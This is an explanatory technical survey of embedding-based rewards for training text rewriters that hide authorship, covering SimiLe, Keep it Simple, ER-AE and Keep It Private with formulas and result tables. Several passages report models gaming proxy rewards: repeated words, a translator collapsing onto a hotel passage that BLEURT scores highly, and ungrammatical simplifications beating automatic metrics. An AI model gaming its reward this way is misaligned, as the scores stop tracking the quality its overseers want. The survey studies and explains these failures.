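# Sentence-embedding rewards for rewriting text: preserving meaning and removing authorship

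## How two embedding models become a training reward

Authorship obfuscation means rewriting a text to hide who wrote it while keeping its meaning. It is useful to people who post under a pseudonym, because their habits of wording and punctuation can still identify them. Institutions have a use for it too. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, rewrite student forum posts because university review boards often forbid the release of anything a student wrote, even when it contains no personal details.

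Two kinds of attack threaten such a writer. In attribution, the attacker has writing samples from a list of candidate authors and names the likeliest one. In verification, the attacker has two texts and decides whether the same person wrote both. Software does this well when it has enough text, but a two-line comment gives it much less to work with. In *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification*, Kirby (2026) reports 98.4% accuracy on PAN21, a public verification test on pairs of fan-fiction stories by authors absent from the training data. The program read up to 4,096 tokens of each story (a token is a word or a piece of one). With 512 tokens, accuracy was 92.6%, though Kirby also used smaller batches in that training run.

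The standard way to train a language model for a rewriting task is to show it many inputs, each paired with the desired output. Translation has millions of such pairs, but obfuscation has almost none. *Keep It Private* (Bao and Carpuat, 2024) describes the supply as "little, if any". The pairs would also be hard to commission, because an annotator can judge whether a rewrite is fluent and faithful but can hardly tell whether a stranger's style still shows through. *TAROT* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2024) gives that difficulty as the reason for collecting no human preferences.

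So a program has to compute the training signal from the original and the rewrite alone. Several groups do this with a pair of pretrained embedding models. One scores how close the rewrite stays to the original in meaning, and the other scores how far it has moved from the original in authorship. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce rewrites that score well on both.

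### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a pretrained model assigns to a text. Texts that the model treats as similar in meaning get nearby embeddings. An authorship embedding is also a list of numbers, but its model is trained to give texts by the same author nearby embeddings, whatever their content.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is calculated by multiplying the embeddings number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For example, if the original text's embedding is (3, 4) and a rewrite's is (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A text at (4, −3) would score (12 − 12)/25 = 0 because it is at a right angle to the original.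 A text at (6, 8) would score 1 because it points in the same direction as (3, 4), and the score depends only on direction.

General-purpose language models do not produce useful sentence embeddings by default. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested this on BERT, then a leading pretrained language model, by comparing the cosine similarity of sentence pairs with human ratings of their relatedness. Averaging BERT's raw outputs gave a mean rank correlation of 55 out of 100 over seven test sets, while averaging GloVe word vectors, an older and cruder method, gave 61. BERT reached 75 after further training on about a million sentence pairs. People had labeled each pair according to whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Most of the useful geometry came from this further training, so the choice of training pairs determines which sentences the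 model places close together.

Reimers and Gurevych mainly wanted to make sentence comparison faster. BERT on its own compares two sentences by processing them together, so finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs of the network, or 65 hours on the hardware they used. With embeddings, the network processes each sentence once, and the whole search takes about five seconds. This speed also helps with a training reward, since a program may have to score hundreds of thousands of rewrites.

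### Contrastive training

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes contrastive training as the dominant recipe behind modern sentence embeddings. The trainer takes a text (the anchor), a second text that belongs with it (the positive) and others that do not (the negatives), and adjusts the network so that the anchor ends up nearer to the positive than to any negative. A common loss function, which Kirby uses for authorship, is

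loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) ÷ ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and the positive, each s⁻ is the similarity between the anchor and one negative, and τ, the temperature, is a small constant. The fraction is the positive's share of the total. Suppose the positive has similarity 0.8, two negatives have 0.7 and 0.3, and τ is 0.1. The positive's share is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.32. If an update raises the positive's similarity to 0.9, its share rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13.

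Adding 0.05 to all three similarities in this formula does not change the loss, because the extra factor cancels. Training therefore fixes how similarities within one model compare with one another, but it does not tie a cosine of 0.9 to any particular amount of shared meaning or style.

The positives for sentence embeddings are texts that someone had reason to pair. Loiseau and colleagues take their meaning score from a model called GTE. According to *LETS-C* (2024), GTE learned first from text pairs collected from many sources and then from pairs with human labels. *mGTE* (2024), which describes a multilingual model in the same family, lists questions paired with their answers, titles with their pages, and sentences with their translations. A question and its answer share a subject but not a meaning, unlike a sentence and its translation, so a high similarity in such a model can indicate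 either a shared meaning or only a shared subject.

For authorship embeddings, the positives are texts by the same author. Most of the obfuscation systems use LUAR, which Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*. It turns a collection of someone's writing into 512 numbers. Each training batch holds 256 collections, two from each of 128 randomly chosen authors, so every collection has one positive and 254 negatives. The largest training set came from a million Reddit users with at least 100 comments each. The temperature is 0.01, which makes the loss sensitive to very small gaps in similarity. Once the positive's similarity score is 0.1 higher than every negative's, the loss is down to about 0.01, and spreading authors further apart barely reduces it.

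Rivera Soto and colleagues built LUAR by taking a pretrained Sentence-BERT network, a model of meaning, and retraining all its parameters on author labels. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) warns that nothing in this training guarantees that LUAR responds to style alone.

With such a model, both attacks compare cosine similarities. A verifier computes the cosine between two texts and labels them "same author" if it exceeds a threshold. An attributor computes the cosine between the disputed text and each candidate's known writing, and picks the candidate with the highest score. A rewrite can defeat one attack but not the other. Suppose it lowers the text's similarity to its author's other writing from 0.9 to 0.6, the verifier's threshold is 0.7, and the next-best candidate scores 0.5. The verifier then wrongly rejects the match, but the attributor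 still picks the right author. The usual authorship reward is one minus the cosine between the rewrite and its original, which resembles the verifier's comparison and doesn't involve other candidates.

Three other measures are used with the two embeddings, sometimes in the reward and sometimes only as a check afterwards. BERTScore uses contextual token embeddings to match each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, then averages the similarities. The acceptability score is a classifier's judgement of whether a sentence is grammatical. The classifier is trained on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The Mutual Implication Score is an entailment score that estimates whether two texts imply each other.

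### Policy optimisation

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it computes, so two runs on the same original usually produce different rewrites. In reinforcement learning, a model that makes choices this way is called a policy. Policy optimisation changes the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely.

Ordinary training would work backwards from the score, through the rewrite, to the model's parameters, and adjust each one slightly in the direction that improves the score. This doesn't work here because the rewrite is made of discrete words, which can't change by small amounts. Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for using reinforcement learning in *AuthorMix*, a system that imitates a chosen author. Their other reason is that no reference rewrites exist.

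Policy optimisation gets round the break by trial and comparison. The program samples several rewrites of one original, scores each, and compares each score with what it could have expected. Bao and Carpuat use self-critical sequence training, where the expectation is simply the mean of the batch of samples. Suppose four rewrites earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6, and the differences, known as advantages, are +0.3, +0.1, 0 and −0.4. The update then changes the parameters in proportion to

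Σ (reward − mean reward) × gradient of log-probability of that rewrite

This makes the first two rewrites more likely, leaves the probability of the third unchanged, and makes the last one less likely. Over thousands of originals, the model gradually shifts towards the features that high-scoring rewrites share.

The model learns only from a ranking of its own attempts, without being given a good rewrite to imitate. If all four samples are near-copies, the update can only favor one near-copy over another. The starting model therefore matters a great deal. Bao and Carpuat tried several, including some already trained to paraphrase, while Loiseau and colleagues started with one that simplifies text.

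The drift also needs a brake. A model that chases a score can move a long way from ordinary language if the score happens to be high there. The common remedy is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

total reward = score − β × KL(current model, starting model)

In practice, the training program estimates the divergence from sampled rewrites. For each one, it subtracts the log-probability under the starting model from the log-probability under the current model. If a rewrite has become twenty times more likely since training began, the difference is log 20, or about 3, which gives a penalty of 0.3 when multiplied by β = 0.1. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the penalty is largest when the current model assigns high probability to text that the starting model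 would hardly ever have produced.

Lambert reports that most training on human preferences still used a KL penalty in 2026, while many projects that train models to reason have dropped it. Those projects can often check directly whether an answer is correct. An embedding reward includes no such check and is closer to a learned preference score, which is an argument for keeping the penalty.

The algorithms in use differ mainly in where the comparison comes from:

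- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and clips the training objective so that a single update gains nothing from changing a token's probability by more than a small factor.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without the critic and, as *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out, compares each output with a group of others sampled for the same input.
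- DPO (direct preference optimisation) works from a collection of pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected output, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measured against the starting model.

In DPO, people normally choose between the two outputs. Loiseau and colleagues instead used the embedding scores to choose, so any of these methods can use the same reward.

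### Joining the two scores

Neither score is useful alone. An exact copy of the original has a perfect meaning score but provides no privacy, while a text on an unrelated subject in a different style may hide the author well but is useless as a rewrite. Training readily leads to both extremes. When Loiseau and colleagues removed the authorship reward, their models tended to copy the input, and when they removed the meaning reward, the output shrank to a few words. Thillainathan and colleagues also found that they needed both components.

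The three systems combine the meaning and authorship scores differently. Loiseau and colleagues add the scores. Bao and Carpuat add the logarithms of the scores, with a weight of 3 on authorship and 2 on meaning (their full reward has other terms, left out here). Thillainathan and colleagues take the geometric mean (the square root of the product), but they use an entailment score for meaning and an authorship score that rises as the text becomes more like a target author's. The table applies each rule to the same invented scores, where "authorship" means distance from the original author.

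| Text | Meaning | Authorship | Plain sum | Weighted logarithms | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | −∞ | 0.00 |
| Unrelated text | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | −4.92 | 0.30 |
| Fair rewrite | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.30 | −2.53 | 0.63 |

With these numbers, all three rules score the fair rewrite highest, but they treat failures differently. Under the plain sum, a copy earns 1, the same as the unrelated text and only 0.3 less than the fair rewrite. The KL penalty in the example above is at least that large, so it could cancel the difference. Under the other two rules, a copy gets the lowest possible reward because a zero on either score overrides the other.

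The veto can also rank a nearly unchanged text below an unrelated one. Consider an edit that changes only a comma and a couple of words, and scores 0.98 for meaning and 0.05 for authorship. The plain sum gives it 1.03, slightly above the unrelated text. The logarithms give it −9.03 and the geometric mean gives it 0.22, both below the unrelated text, which avoids the veto only because its meaning score is 0.1 and not 0. Such a heavy penalty for copying pushes a model away from its input early in training, and the result then depends heavily on how low the meaning model scores a text that has lost the original meaning.

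The plain sum also depends on the scale of each model's scores, while the rankings from the logarithms and the geometric mean do not. Contrastive training only loosely constrains the absolute size of a cosine, so two models may spread their scores over quite different ranges. Suppose the authorship model in the table used only a quarter of the range, so that the fair rewrite scored 0.125 instead of 0.5. Its plain sum would fall to 0.925, and the copy would win with 1. The other two methods would rank the three texts as before, because dividing every authorship score by four lowers all the logarithmic results by the same amount and shrinks all the geometric means by the same factor. Adding raw cosines from two separate models assumes that a difference of 0.01 on one counts as much as a difference of 0.01 on the other, which would have to be checked for each pair of models.

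With equal weights, the two multiplicative rules rank any set of texts in the same order, because the logarithm of the geometric mean is half the sum of the logarithms. But policy optimisation also uses the size of the reward. A score of zero has a logarithm of minus infinity, which would make the mean of a whole batch minus infinity, so a program that uses logarithms needs a positive lower limit on the scores. The geometric mean stays finite without one, as long as neither score is negative, which a raw cosine can be.

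### What "unsupervised" means here

Bao and Carpuat, and Loiseau and colleagues, both call their methods unsupervised, meaning that training uses ordinary texts and model scores but no example rewrites. The methods still rely on supervision indirectly, through the data used to train the scoring models. Sentence-BERT learned from about a million sentence pairs with human labels, GTE from harvested pairs and then human-labelled ones, LUAR from text with account names attached, and the acceptability classifier from labelled sentences. Researchers collected this data for other purposes, such as search or the study of inference, and did not ask annotators whether a disguised restaurant review still made the same complaint.

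This gap between the score and the intended quality makes hard training risky. Over-optimisation means raising a proxy score so far that the quality it stands for stops improving or begins to fall. According to Lambert, an over-optimised language model can repeat text, suddenly switch languages or produce too many special characters while its reward is still rising.

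## Semantic similarity as a reward in translation and simplification, 2019 to 2021

Most components of today's obfuscation rewards come from earlier work on machine translation and text simplification. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) trained translation systems using the similarity of sentence embeddings as a reward, which they believed no one had done before in neural translation. The reward compared each output with a human reference translation.

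### A translation reward with partial credit

Researchers who tuned translation systems to maximize a score had mostly used BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences in the output also occur in the reference. BLEU gives no credit for synonyms and can score a wrong translation above a right one. For the reference "Workers have begun to clean up in Röszke", one system produced "Workers are beginning to clean up workers", which gets a BLEU score of 29 out of 100. The better translation, "In Röszke, workers are beginning to clean up", gets 26. The first has an embedding similarity to the reference of 69, and the second has 95.

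BLEU also gives many candidates the same score, and a training method that learns by comparing candidates learns nothing from a tie. Wieting and colleagues took the eight leading translations of each German validation sentence and compared their scores in pairs. About 15% of the pairs tied under BLEU, against 1% under their own score, SimiLe:

SimiLe = LP^0.25 × SIM

LP = exp(1 − longer length ÷ shorter length)

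SIM is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the output and the reference. A sentence's embedding is the average of its word and word-piece embeddings, which the team trained on 16.77 million pairs of paraphrases. LP is a length penalty that equals 1 when the two sentences have the same length and falls as their lengths diverge.

The team added the penalty because, in early experiments with SIM alone, nothing stopped the models from writing long sentences that repeated words. This was partly because SIM averages word embeddings. Writing a sentence twice doesn't change the average, so the doubled text still has a similarity of 1 to the original. Penalizing only long outputs made the models favor short ones, so the final version penalizes a difference in length in either direction. With a 10-word reference, a 12-word translation keeps 95% of its similarity score, and a translation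 of 20 or 5 words keeps 78%.

Averaging also discards word order. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have identical embeddings under such a model, so SIM can't measure whether a sentence is grammatical. Wieting and colleagues dealt with fluency in the training objective instead.

They used minimum risk training. For each source sentence, the system lists eight candidate translations, and the training program computes their expected cost:

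risk = Σ (1 − SimiLe of candidate) × candidate's share of the probability

Suppose there are only two candidates, with SimiLe scores of 0.7 and 0.9 and probability shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The risk is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. If an update makes the shares equal, the risk drops to 0.20. The full objective gave 60–80% of the weight to this risk and the rest to ordinary training on the reference translations, which teaches fluent word order. An obfuscation system has no reference rewrites to train on in this way.

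The table compares ordinary training with SimiLe training for translation into English. Translators rated how well 200 sentences per language conveyed the reference's meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Source language | BLEU, ordinary | BLEU, SimiLe | SIM, ordinary | SIM, SimiLe | Human rating, ordinary | Human rating, SimiLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.5 | 28.6 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
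| Czech | 17.0 | 17.6 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Russian | 17.9 | 18.4 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.5 | 15.5 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

In all four languages, training on SimiLe raised BLEU more than training on BLEU did. But in the human evaluation, only one of the three gains over ordinary training, the one for Russian, was statistically significant. The ratings were also low throughout, since a 1 on this scale means the translation has the right topic but the wrong meaning.

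For Turkish, both automatic scores rose while the human rating fell by a fifth. Wieting and colleagues found a lot of repetition in the output for Turkish and suspect that SimiLe only works well if the starting system already translates reasonably well. The length penalty does little to prevent repetition when the repeated words replace others. For example, one bad translation, "In the 21st century, the 21st century is servants", is only a word longer than its reference.

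More elaborate scores can fail more severely. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used minimum risk training with several scores, including BLEURT, a neural model trained to predict human ratings of translations. In English-to-German translation, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The system translated more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences as one of two nearly identical passages praising a hotel. BLEURT gives this text 0.87 even when the reference is "123". Yan and colleagues link the hotel text to the many hotel reviews in the training data. Training on BERTScore, which matches individual tokens, caused no such collapse, and adding an ordinary likelihood loss made training on the weaker scores more robust.

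### Simplification and the self-critical loss

In *Keep it Simple*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 medium to simplify paragraphs, using seven million English news articles and no reference outputs. They used human simplifications to choose targets and thresholds for the reward, but not to train the model. The reward is the product of scores for simplicity, fluency and salience (how much of the original's content survives), along with some pass-or-fail rules.

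Their training loss follows from the aim of raising the expected reward, J. If p(y) is the probability that the model produces rewrite y, and R(y) is the reward for that rewrite, then

J = Σ p(y) × R(y)

Changing the model's parameters changes p(y) but not R(y), so

gradient of J = Σ R(y) × gradient of p(y) = Σ p(y) × R(y) × gradient of log p(y)

The last step works because the gradient of log p(y) is the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y). The sum now weights each rewrite by its probability, so it is an average over the model's outputs. A program can therefore estimate it from a few samples without differentiating the reward.

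This estimate is noisy. If all rewards are positive, training pushes up the probability of whatever the program samples, including poor rewrites. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, b, from every reward. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) explains that this doesn't change the average gradient as long as b doesn't depend on the sampled output. The baseline contributes b × Σ p(y) × gradient of log p(y), which equals b × the gradient of Σ p(y). Probabilities always add up to 1, so that gradient is zero.

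Rennie and colleagues used the model's own default output as the baseline: the caption it writes when it always picks the likeliest next word. Laban and colleagues found that the sample and the default output could earn nearly equal rewards in 30% of cases, leaving almost nothing to learn. They instead sampled k rewrites and used their mean reward, R̄:

L = Σ (R̄ − Rⱼ) × log p(yⱼ)

The reward has a minus sign because training minimizes L. Suppose four rewrites receive rewards of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, the last because it broke a rule. The mean is 0.3, so the second rewrite is 0.1 above it and becomes more likely. Without the failed rewrite, the mean would be 0.4 and the second rewrite would gain nothing. When a model often breaks the rules, the failures lower the mean, so the model also learns from rewrites that are only better than a failure.

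The mean includes the sample's own reward, so this baseline isn't fully independent of the sample. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) proves that this multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 1/k, or 7/8 for eight samples, without changing its direction. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, had already compared each image caption's reward with the mean reward of the others, which gives the same differences multiplied by k/(k − 1). GRPO also subtracts the group mean, then divides by the group's standard deviation (*What Broke & Why*, 2026).

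Laban and colleagues compared the older method against k = 4, 6 and 8, training six models for each setting. Larger values of k gave higher and steadier rewards, and the team chose k = 8 because GPU memory was limited.

### Coverage, fluency and guardrails

*Keep it Simple* measures salience with a coverage score instead of a cosine similarity. It blanks out every word in the original except common function words, which removes about 40% of the text. A second model then uses the rewrite to fill in the blanks, and the more words it recovers, the higher the score. Human simplifications average about 0.76.

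The coverage model comes from an earlier summarization system that Laban, Hsi and colleagues trained without example summaries (*The Summary Loop*, 2021). The model could fill in a third of the blanks by guessing from the surrounding text alone, so the score counted only the improvement from seeing the summary. The test allows for some rewording, since human summaries averaging 46 words helped the model more than the first 46 words of the article. But the model must still recover the original's exact words, which could work against obfuscation, because an author's choice of words is part of what a rewrite has to hide.

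Coverage doesn't reward proper sentences, since the blanks don't include function words or punctuation. The fluency reward therefore has two parts. The first compares the average log-probability per token of the rewrite with that of the original, using a fixed language model. The rewrite scores 1 if it is at least as probable, 0 if it falls short by 1.3 or more, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. A generator can learn to exploit a fixed scorer's weaknesses, for instance by changing capitalization, so the second part is a classifier that keeps changing during training.

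This classifier, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a paragraph is real rather than written by the generator. Whenever the program has collected 2,000 new examples, it retrains the discriminator on original paragraphs and recent rewrites. A trick that raised the fluency score earlier can then become a sign of machine writing. However, the discriminator never compares a rewrite with its original, so it can't detect a change of meaning if the rewrite is fluent.

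The pass-or-fail rules are called guardrails, and breaking one cancels the whole reward. *Keep it Simple* has two:

- The brevity guardrail requires the rewrite to be between 0.6 and 1.5 times as long as the original, a range that includes 98% of the human simplifications.
- The inaccuracy guardrail rejects any rewrite that names a person, place or other entity missing from the original. It would also reject a harmless change from La Paz to Bolivia, but Laban and colleagues found that new names in generated text were mostly errors.

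The summarization system in *The Summary Loop* needed other rules because its model repeated phrases, stopped in mid-sentence and sometimes wrote every summary to the pattern "X talks with Y about the Z". Each rule penalizes a fault that the developers had already seen, so a new fault goes unpenalized until someone notices it.

*Keep it Simple* scored 0.709 on SARI, the main automatic test of simplification, ahead of 0.677 for the best competing system. Laban and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to answer questions about news articles. Readers of the model's versions took 143 seconds on average, 18% less than the 174 seconds for the originals. This was partly because the model's versions were 13% shorter. After adjusting for length, the speed-up was 6%, compared with 15% for human simplifications. The rewrites also lost details. For example, libraries that "brought camp into kids' homes"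 became libraries that "brought camp in", a change that neither guardrail would catch.

The most worrying result came from removing the fluency reward. The resulting model produced ungrammatical text such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone", yet it beat the full model on SARI (0.718 against 0.709), BLEU (0.611 against 0.526) and coverage (0.90 against 0.64). The extra full stops made its sentences shorter and therefore "simpler", while the content words it kept helped with coverage.

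### Hiding authors with word embeddings

Bo, Ding and colleagues (2019) applied an embedding reward to the task of removing authorship in *ER-AE*, which they published at a conference in 2021. The system rewrites a review one word at a time and needs no author labels for training. Its underlying network, an autoencoder, first learns to reproduce its input, which makes it a poor source of alternative words. When the original word was "several", for example, the network gave that word a probability of 98%.

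The reward spreads the probability over words with similar meanings. For each position, it credits the network's top five candidates and some randomly drawn words in proportion to the cosine similarity between their word embeddings and the original word's, so it compares individual words rather than whole sentences. Bo and colleagues capped the credit at 0.85 so that the original word would earn no more than a close synonym. After this training, the network gave "many" a probability of 55%, "some" 20% and "several" 14%.

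The system then chooses words with a method based on differential privacy, which limits how much the output can reveal about the input. In its basic form, the guarantee is that replacing one input text with any other changes the probability of a given output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy. For each position, the system does the following:

1. It samples five times from the network's distribution to form a small set of likely words, and puts the rest of the 20,000-word vocabulary in a second set.
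2. It picks one of the two sets at random, favoring the one with more total probability. A smaller ε weakens this preference.
3. It draws a word from the chosen set, with equal chances for each.

In two worked examples, this gave a suitable word about 70% of the time, while the standard mechanism, applied to the whole vocabulary, did so less than 0.2% of the time. However, the privacy guarantee is weaker. The privacy loss per word is ε plus the logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 3 + 9.9 = 12.9 in the main experiment. A given word may therefore be about 400,000 times more likely with one original than with another, and these factors multiply over the length of the text. Because this bound is so loose, the case for the system's privacy depends on how well it withstands an actual attack.

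Bo and colleagues tested it on reviews by 100 prolific Yelp users. An attribution program identified the right author for 55% of the original texts and 9.8% of the rewrites. Without the embedding reward, it identified the author of 9.7% of the rewrites, so the reward had almost no effect on privacy. The reward did help preserve meaning, raising the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of original and rewrite from 0.62 to 0.75. The model that produced these embeddings wasn't used in training, so this similarity is a fairer check than the reward itself.

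A score of 0.75 does not rule out nonsense. One rewrite replaced "complaining", "get" and "exactly" with "disappointing", "make" and "occult", producing "i'm not disappointing because you do make occult what you pay for". Bo and colleagues attribute "occult" to gaps in the word embeddings, though the sampling method can also pick an unrelated word by chance.

Later systems reused much of this work. Liu, Agarwal and May (2024), in *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization*, adapted SimiLe's length penalty after some of their models produced empty or very short texts. Bao and Carpuat took the k-sample loss, the coverage and fluency rewards and the brevity guardrail from *Keep it Simple*. Loiseau and colleagues started from the trained *Keep it Simple* model. *ER-AE* was a precedent for hiding authorship without labelled authors, but Bao and Carpuat replaced its custom network with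 general-purpose language models and its word-by-word reward with scores for the whole text.

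## Keep It Private: training on Reddit comments with guardrails

*Keep It Private* (Bao and Carpuat, June 2024) uses the training method of *Keep it Simple* to hide authorship. It replaces the simplicity score with a LUAR distance and adds a sentence-embedding similarity alongside the coverage score to check meaning. The system is meant for ordinary forum users, who each write short comments and are one among thousands. Most earlier obfuscation work used small groups of authors with plenty of text from each.

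### Four starting models

Bao and Carpuat trained four versions of the system, which they call KiP for short:

- KiP-GPT2 starts from GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters), the model that Laban and colleagues used for simplification.
- KiP-BART starts from BART-large (406 million), which encodes the whole input before it begins to write.
- KiP-BART-Para starts from a copy of BART that first learned to paraphrase from 173,500 pairs of texts, most of them similar questions from the website Quora.
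- KiP-DIPPER starts from DIPPER (770 million), a paraphrasing model that learned from 152,000 pairs of passages from translated novels. Users can set how much it changes the words and their order.

DIPPER trains on pairs of translations of the same passage, which are fairly close to examples of the task because they have the same content in different styles. KiP needs no example rewrites for its own training, but the two versions that hide authors best both start from a model already trained on many paraphrases.

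Keep It Private trained its model on 7.12 million Reddit comments by 30,000 authors. It joined comments by the same author in the same forum into texts of at least 250 words. It then put the texts in lowercase and removed line breaks, doubled spaces and doubled punctuation, to push the model towards more substantial edits. The self-critical loss used eight rewrites of each original. It had no KL penalty, so only the reward could keep the model close to ordinary English.

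### The reward

The full reward for a rewrite is

R = 3 log(LUAR distance) + 2 log(SBERT similarity) + log(fluency) + log(acceptability) + Σ log(1 − G)

The LUAR distance is the usual authorship reward, SBERT stands for Sentence-BERT, and fluency is the two-part score from *Keep it Simple*. Bao and Carpuat also kept the coverage score, although it doesn't appear in their formula. They chose the weights after a small search in early experiments. Exponentiating both sides turns the sum into a product, with the LUAR distance cubed and the SBERT similarity squared.

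The acceptability term uses a classifier to judge whether the original and the rewrite are each grammatical and, unusually, rewards agreement between the two judgements. A rewrite of an ungrammatical comment therefore scores higher if it stays ungrammatical than if it corrects the grammar. This suits the goal of changing only style, but it weakens the incentive to produce readable text, because many Reddit comments are not in standard English.

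Each G is 1 if the rewrite breaks a guardrail and 0 otherwise. One guardrail requires the rewrite to be between 0.8 and 1.4 times as long as the original, a narrower range than the one for simplification. The other prohibits repeating any sequence of three tokens. This is strict for a 250-word text, since a phrase like "one of the" could easily occur twice in good writing.

A broken guardrail contributes log 0, so the program has to substitute a large negative number, and the choice of number affects what the model learns from the other samples. Suppose seven rewrites score about −4 each and the eighth breaks a rule and gets −20. The mean is −6, so the seven have advantages of about +2. A difference of 0.3 between two of them is small next to the advantage they all get for not breaking the rule, so while failures are common, the model mostly learns to avoid them.

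The table applies the formula to each system's average scores on Reddit comments to show roughly how the two embedding terms trade off. The results are approximate because the average of the logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. The normalizer is a simple program that tidies spacing and punctuation, and the DIPPER row is the untrained model with both of its controls set to 60 out of 100.

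| System | LUAR distance | SBERT similarity | 3 log(LUAR) | 2 log(SBERT) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizer | 0.145 | 0.990 | −5.79 | −0.02 | −5.81 |
| BART-Para | 0.338 | 0.823 | −3.25 | −0.39 | −3.64 |
| KiP-BART-Para | 0.426 | 0.771 | −2.56 | −0.52 | −3.08 |
| DIPPER | 0.388 | 0.834 | −2.84 | −0.36 | −3.20 |
| KiP-DIPPER | 0.452 | 0.701 | −2.38 | −0.71 | −3.09 |

The two KiP models score almost the same, although KiP-DIPPER has lost much more similarity to the original. Around these values, an extra 0.01 of LUAR distance raises the reward as much as an extra 0.027 of SBERT similarity. The reward therefore rises when a model gives up meaning for distance, as long as it loses less than about 2.7 points of similarity for each point of distance it gains. Training improved BART-Para's sum by 0.56 but DIPPER's by only 0.11, because DIPPER's lower similarity cancelled most of its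 gain in distance.

### Finding 100 authors among 68,000

For the main test, Bao and Carpuat took 16 comments, averaging 37 words each, from each of 100 Reddit authors who were not in the training data. An attacker using LUAR combined each author's 16 rewritten comments into a profile and compared it with the profiles of 68,000 candidates, including one built from other, unmodified comments by the same author. The top-8 hit rate is the share of authors whose own candidate profile was among the eight closest.

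| System | Top-8 hit rate (%) | Verifier score | SBERT | Acceptability | Length (% of original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 93 | 71.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
| Normalizer | 30 | 71.5 | 99.0 | 90.1 | 100 |
| Round-trip translation | 56 | 71.8 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 100 |
| BART-Para | 18 | 62.4 | 82.3 | 73.4 | 118 |
| DIPPER | 10 | 62.6 | 83.4 | 77.1 | 128 |
| KiP-GPT2 | 9 | 72.8 | 78.6 | 76.7 | 478 |
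| KiP-BART | 11 | 55.9 | 73.5 | 66.7 | 146 |
| KiP-BART-Para | 4 | 46.6 | 77.1 | 61.5 | 90 |
| KiP-DIPPER | 2 | 42.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 | 93 |

The hit rate falls from 93% to 4% with KiP-BART-Para and 2% with KiP-DIPPER. With 100 authors, each percentage point is one author, so the difference between the two systems could easily be chance. Both rates are still well above random guessing, which would put the right author in the top eight about 0.01% of the time.

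Much of this fall doesn't require a language model. The normalizer changes no words, yet it cuts the hit rate from 93% to 30%, more than translating the comments into German and back does. Its sample output is entirely in lowercase, so removing capital letters probably accounts for much of the effect. LUAR evidently relies heavily on surface habits that a few lines of code can remove. It is therefore fairer to compare KiP with 30%, or with the 10% and 18% that the paraphrasing models reach before any training on the reward, than with 93%.

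The attacker also uses LUAR, the same embedding model as the reward. The test is only partly circular, because training compares each rewrite with its own original, while the attacker compares it with other writing by the same person. But a rewrite that exploits a quirk of LUAR will do well in both. The SBERT similarity has the same weakness as a measure of meaning. The acceptability figures also need some care, because unedited comments score exactly 100, which suggests that the column measures agreement with the original's grammar or is scaled to it.

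### An attacker outside the reward

The verifier score in the table comes from a program that had no part in training. It counts how often common sequences of four characters occur in each of two texts and computes the cosine similarity between the counts. Above one threshold, its answer is "same author", and below a lower threshold it is "different authors". In between, it leaves the pair unanswered. The score, called c@1, is a form of accuracy that gives partial credit for unanswered pairs:

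c@1 = (correct + unanswered × correct ÷ n) ÷ n

If a verifier gets 60 of 100 pairs right and leaves 20 unanswered, it scores (60 + 20 × 0.6)/100 = 0.72, or 72 on the table's scale.

Training on the reward helped against this verifier, lowering the score from 62.4 for BART-Para to 46.6 for KiP-BART-Para, and from 62.6 for DIPPER to 42.3 for KiP-DIPPER. These drops are the best evidence that KiP removes something more general than what LUAR measures.

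It is unclear how strong the verifier is. It was a baseline in a 2022 competition described in *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022* (Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues, 2022). It beat all seven submitted systems on the average of five measures, but its c@1 was only 0.496, about what guessing would give. The competition used unusually hard pairs, such as an essay and a set of text messages. The verifier labelled 9,199 of the 10,478 pairs "same author", although only half of all the pairs were.

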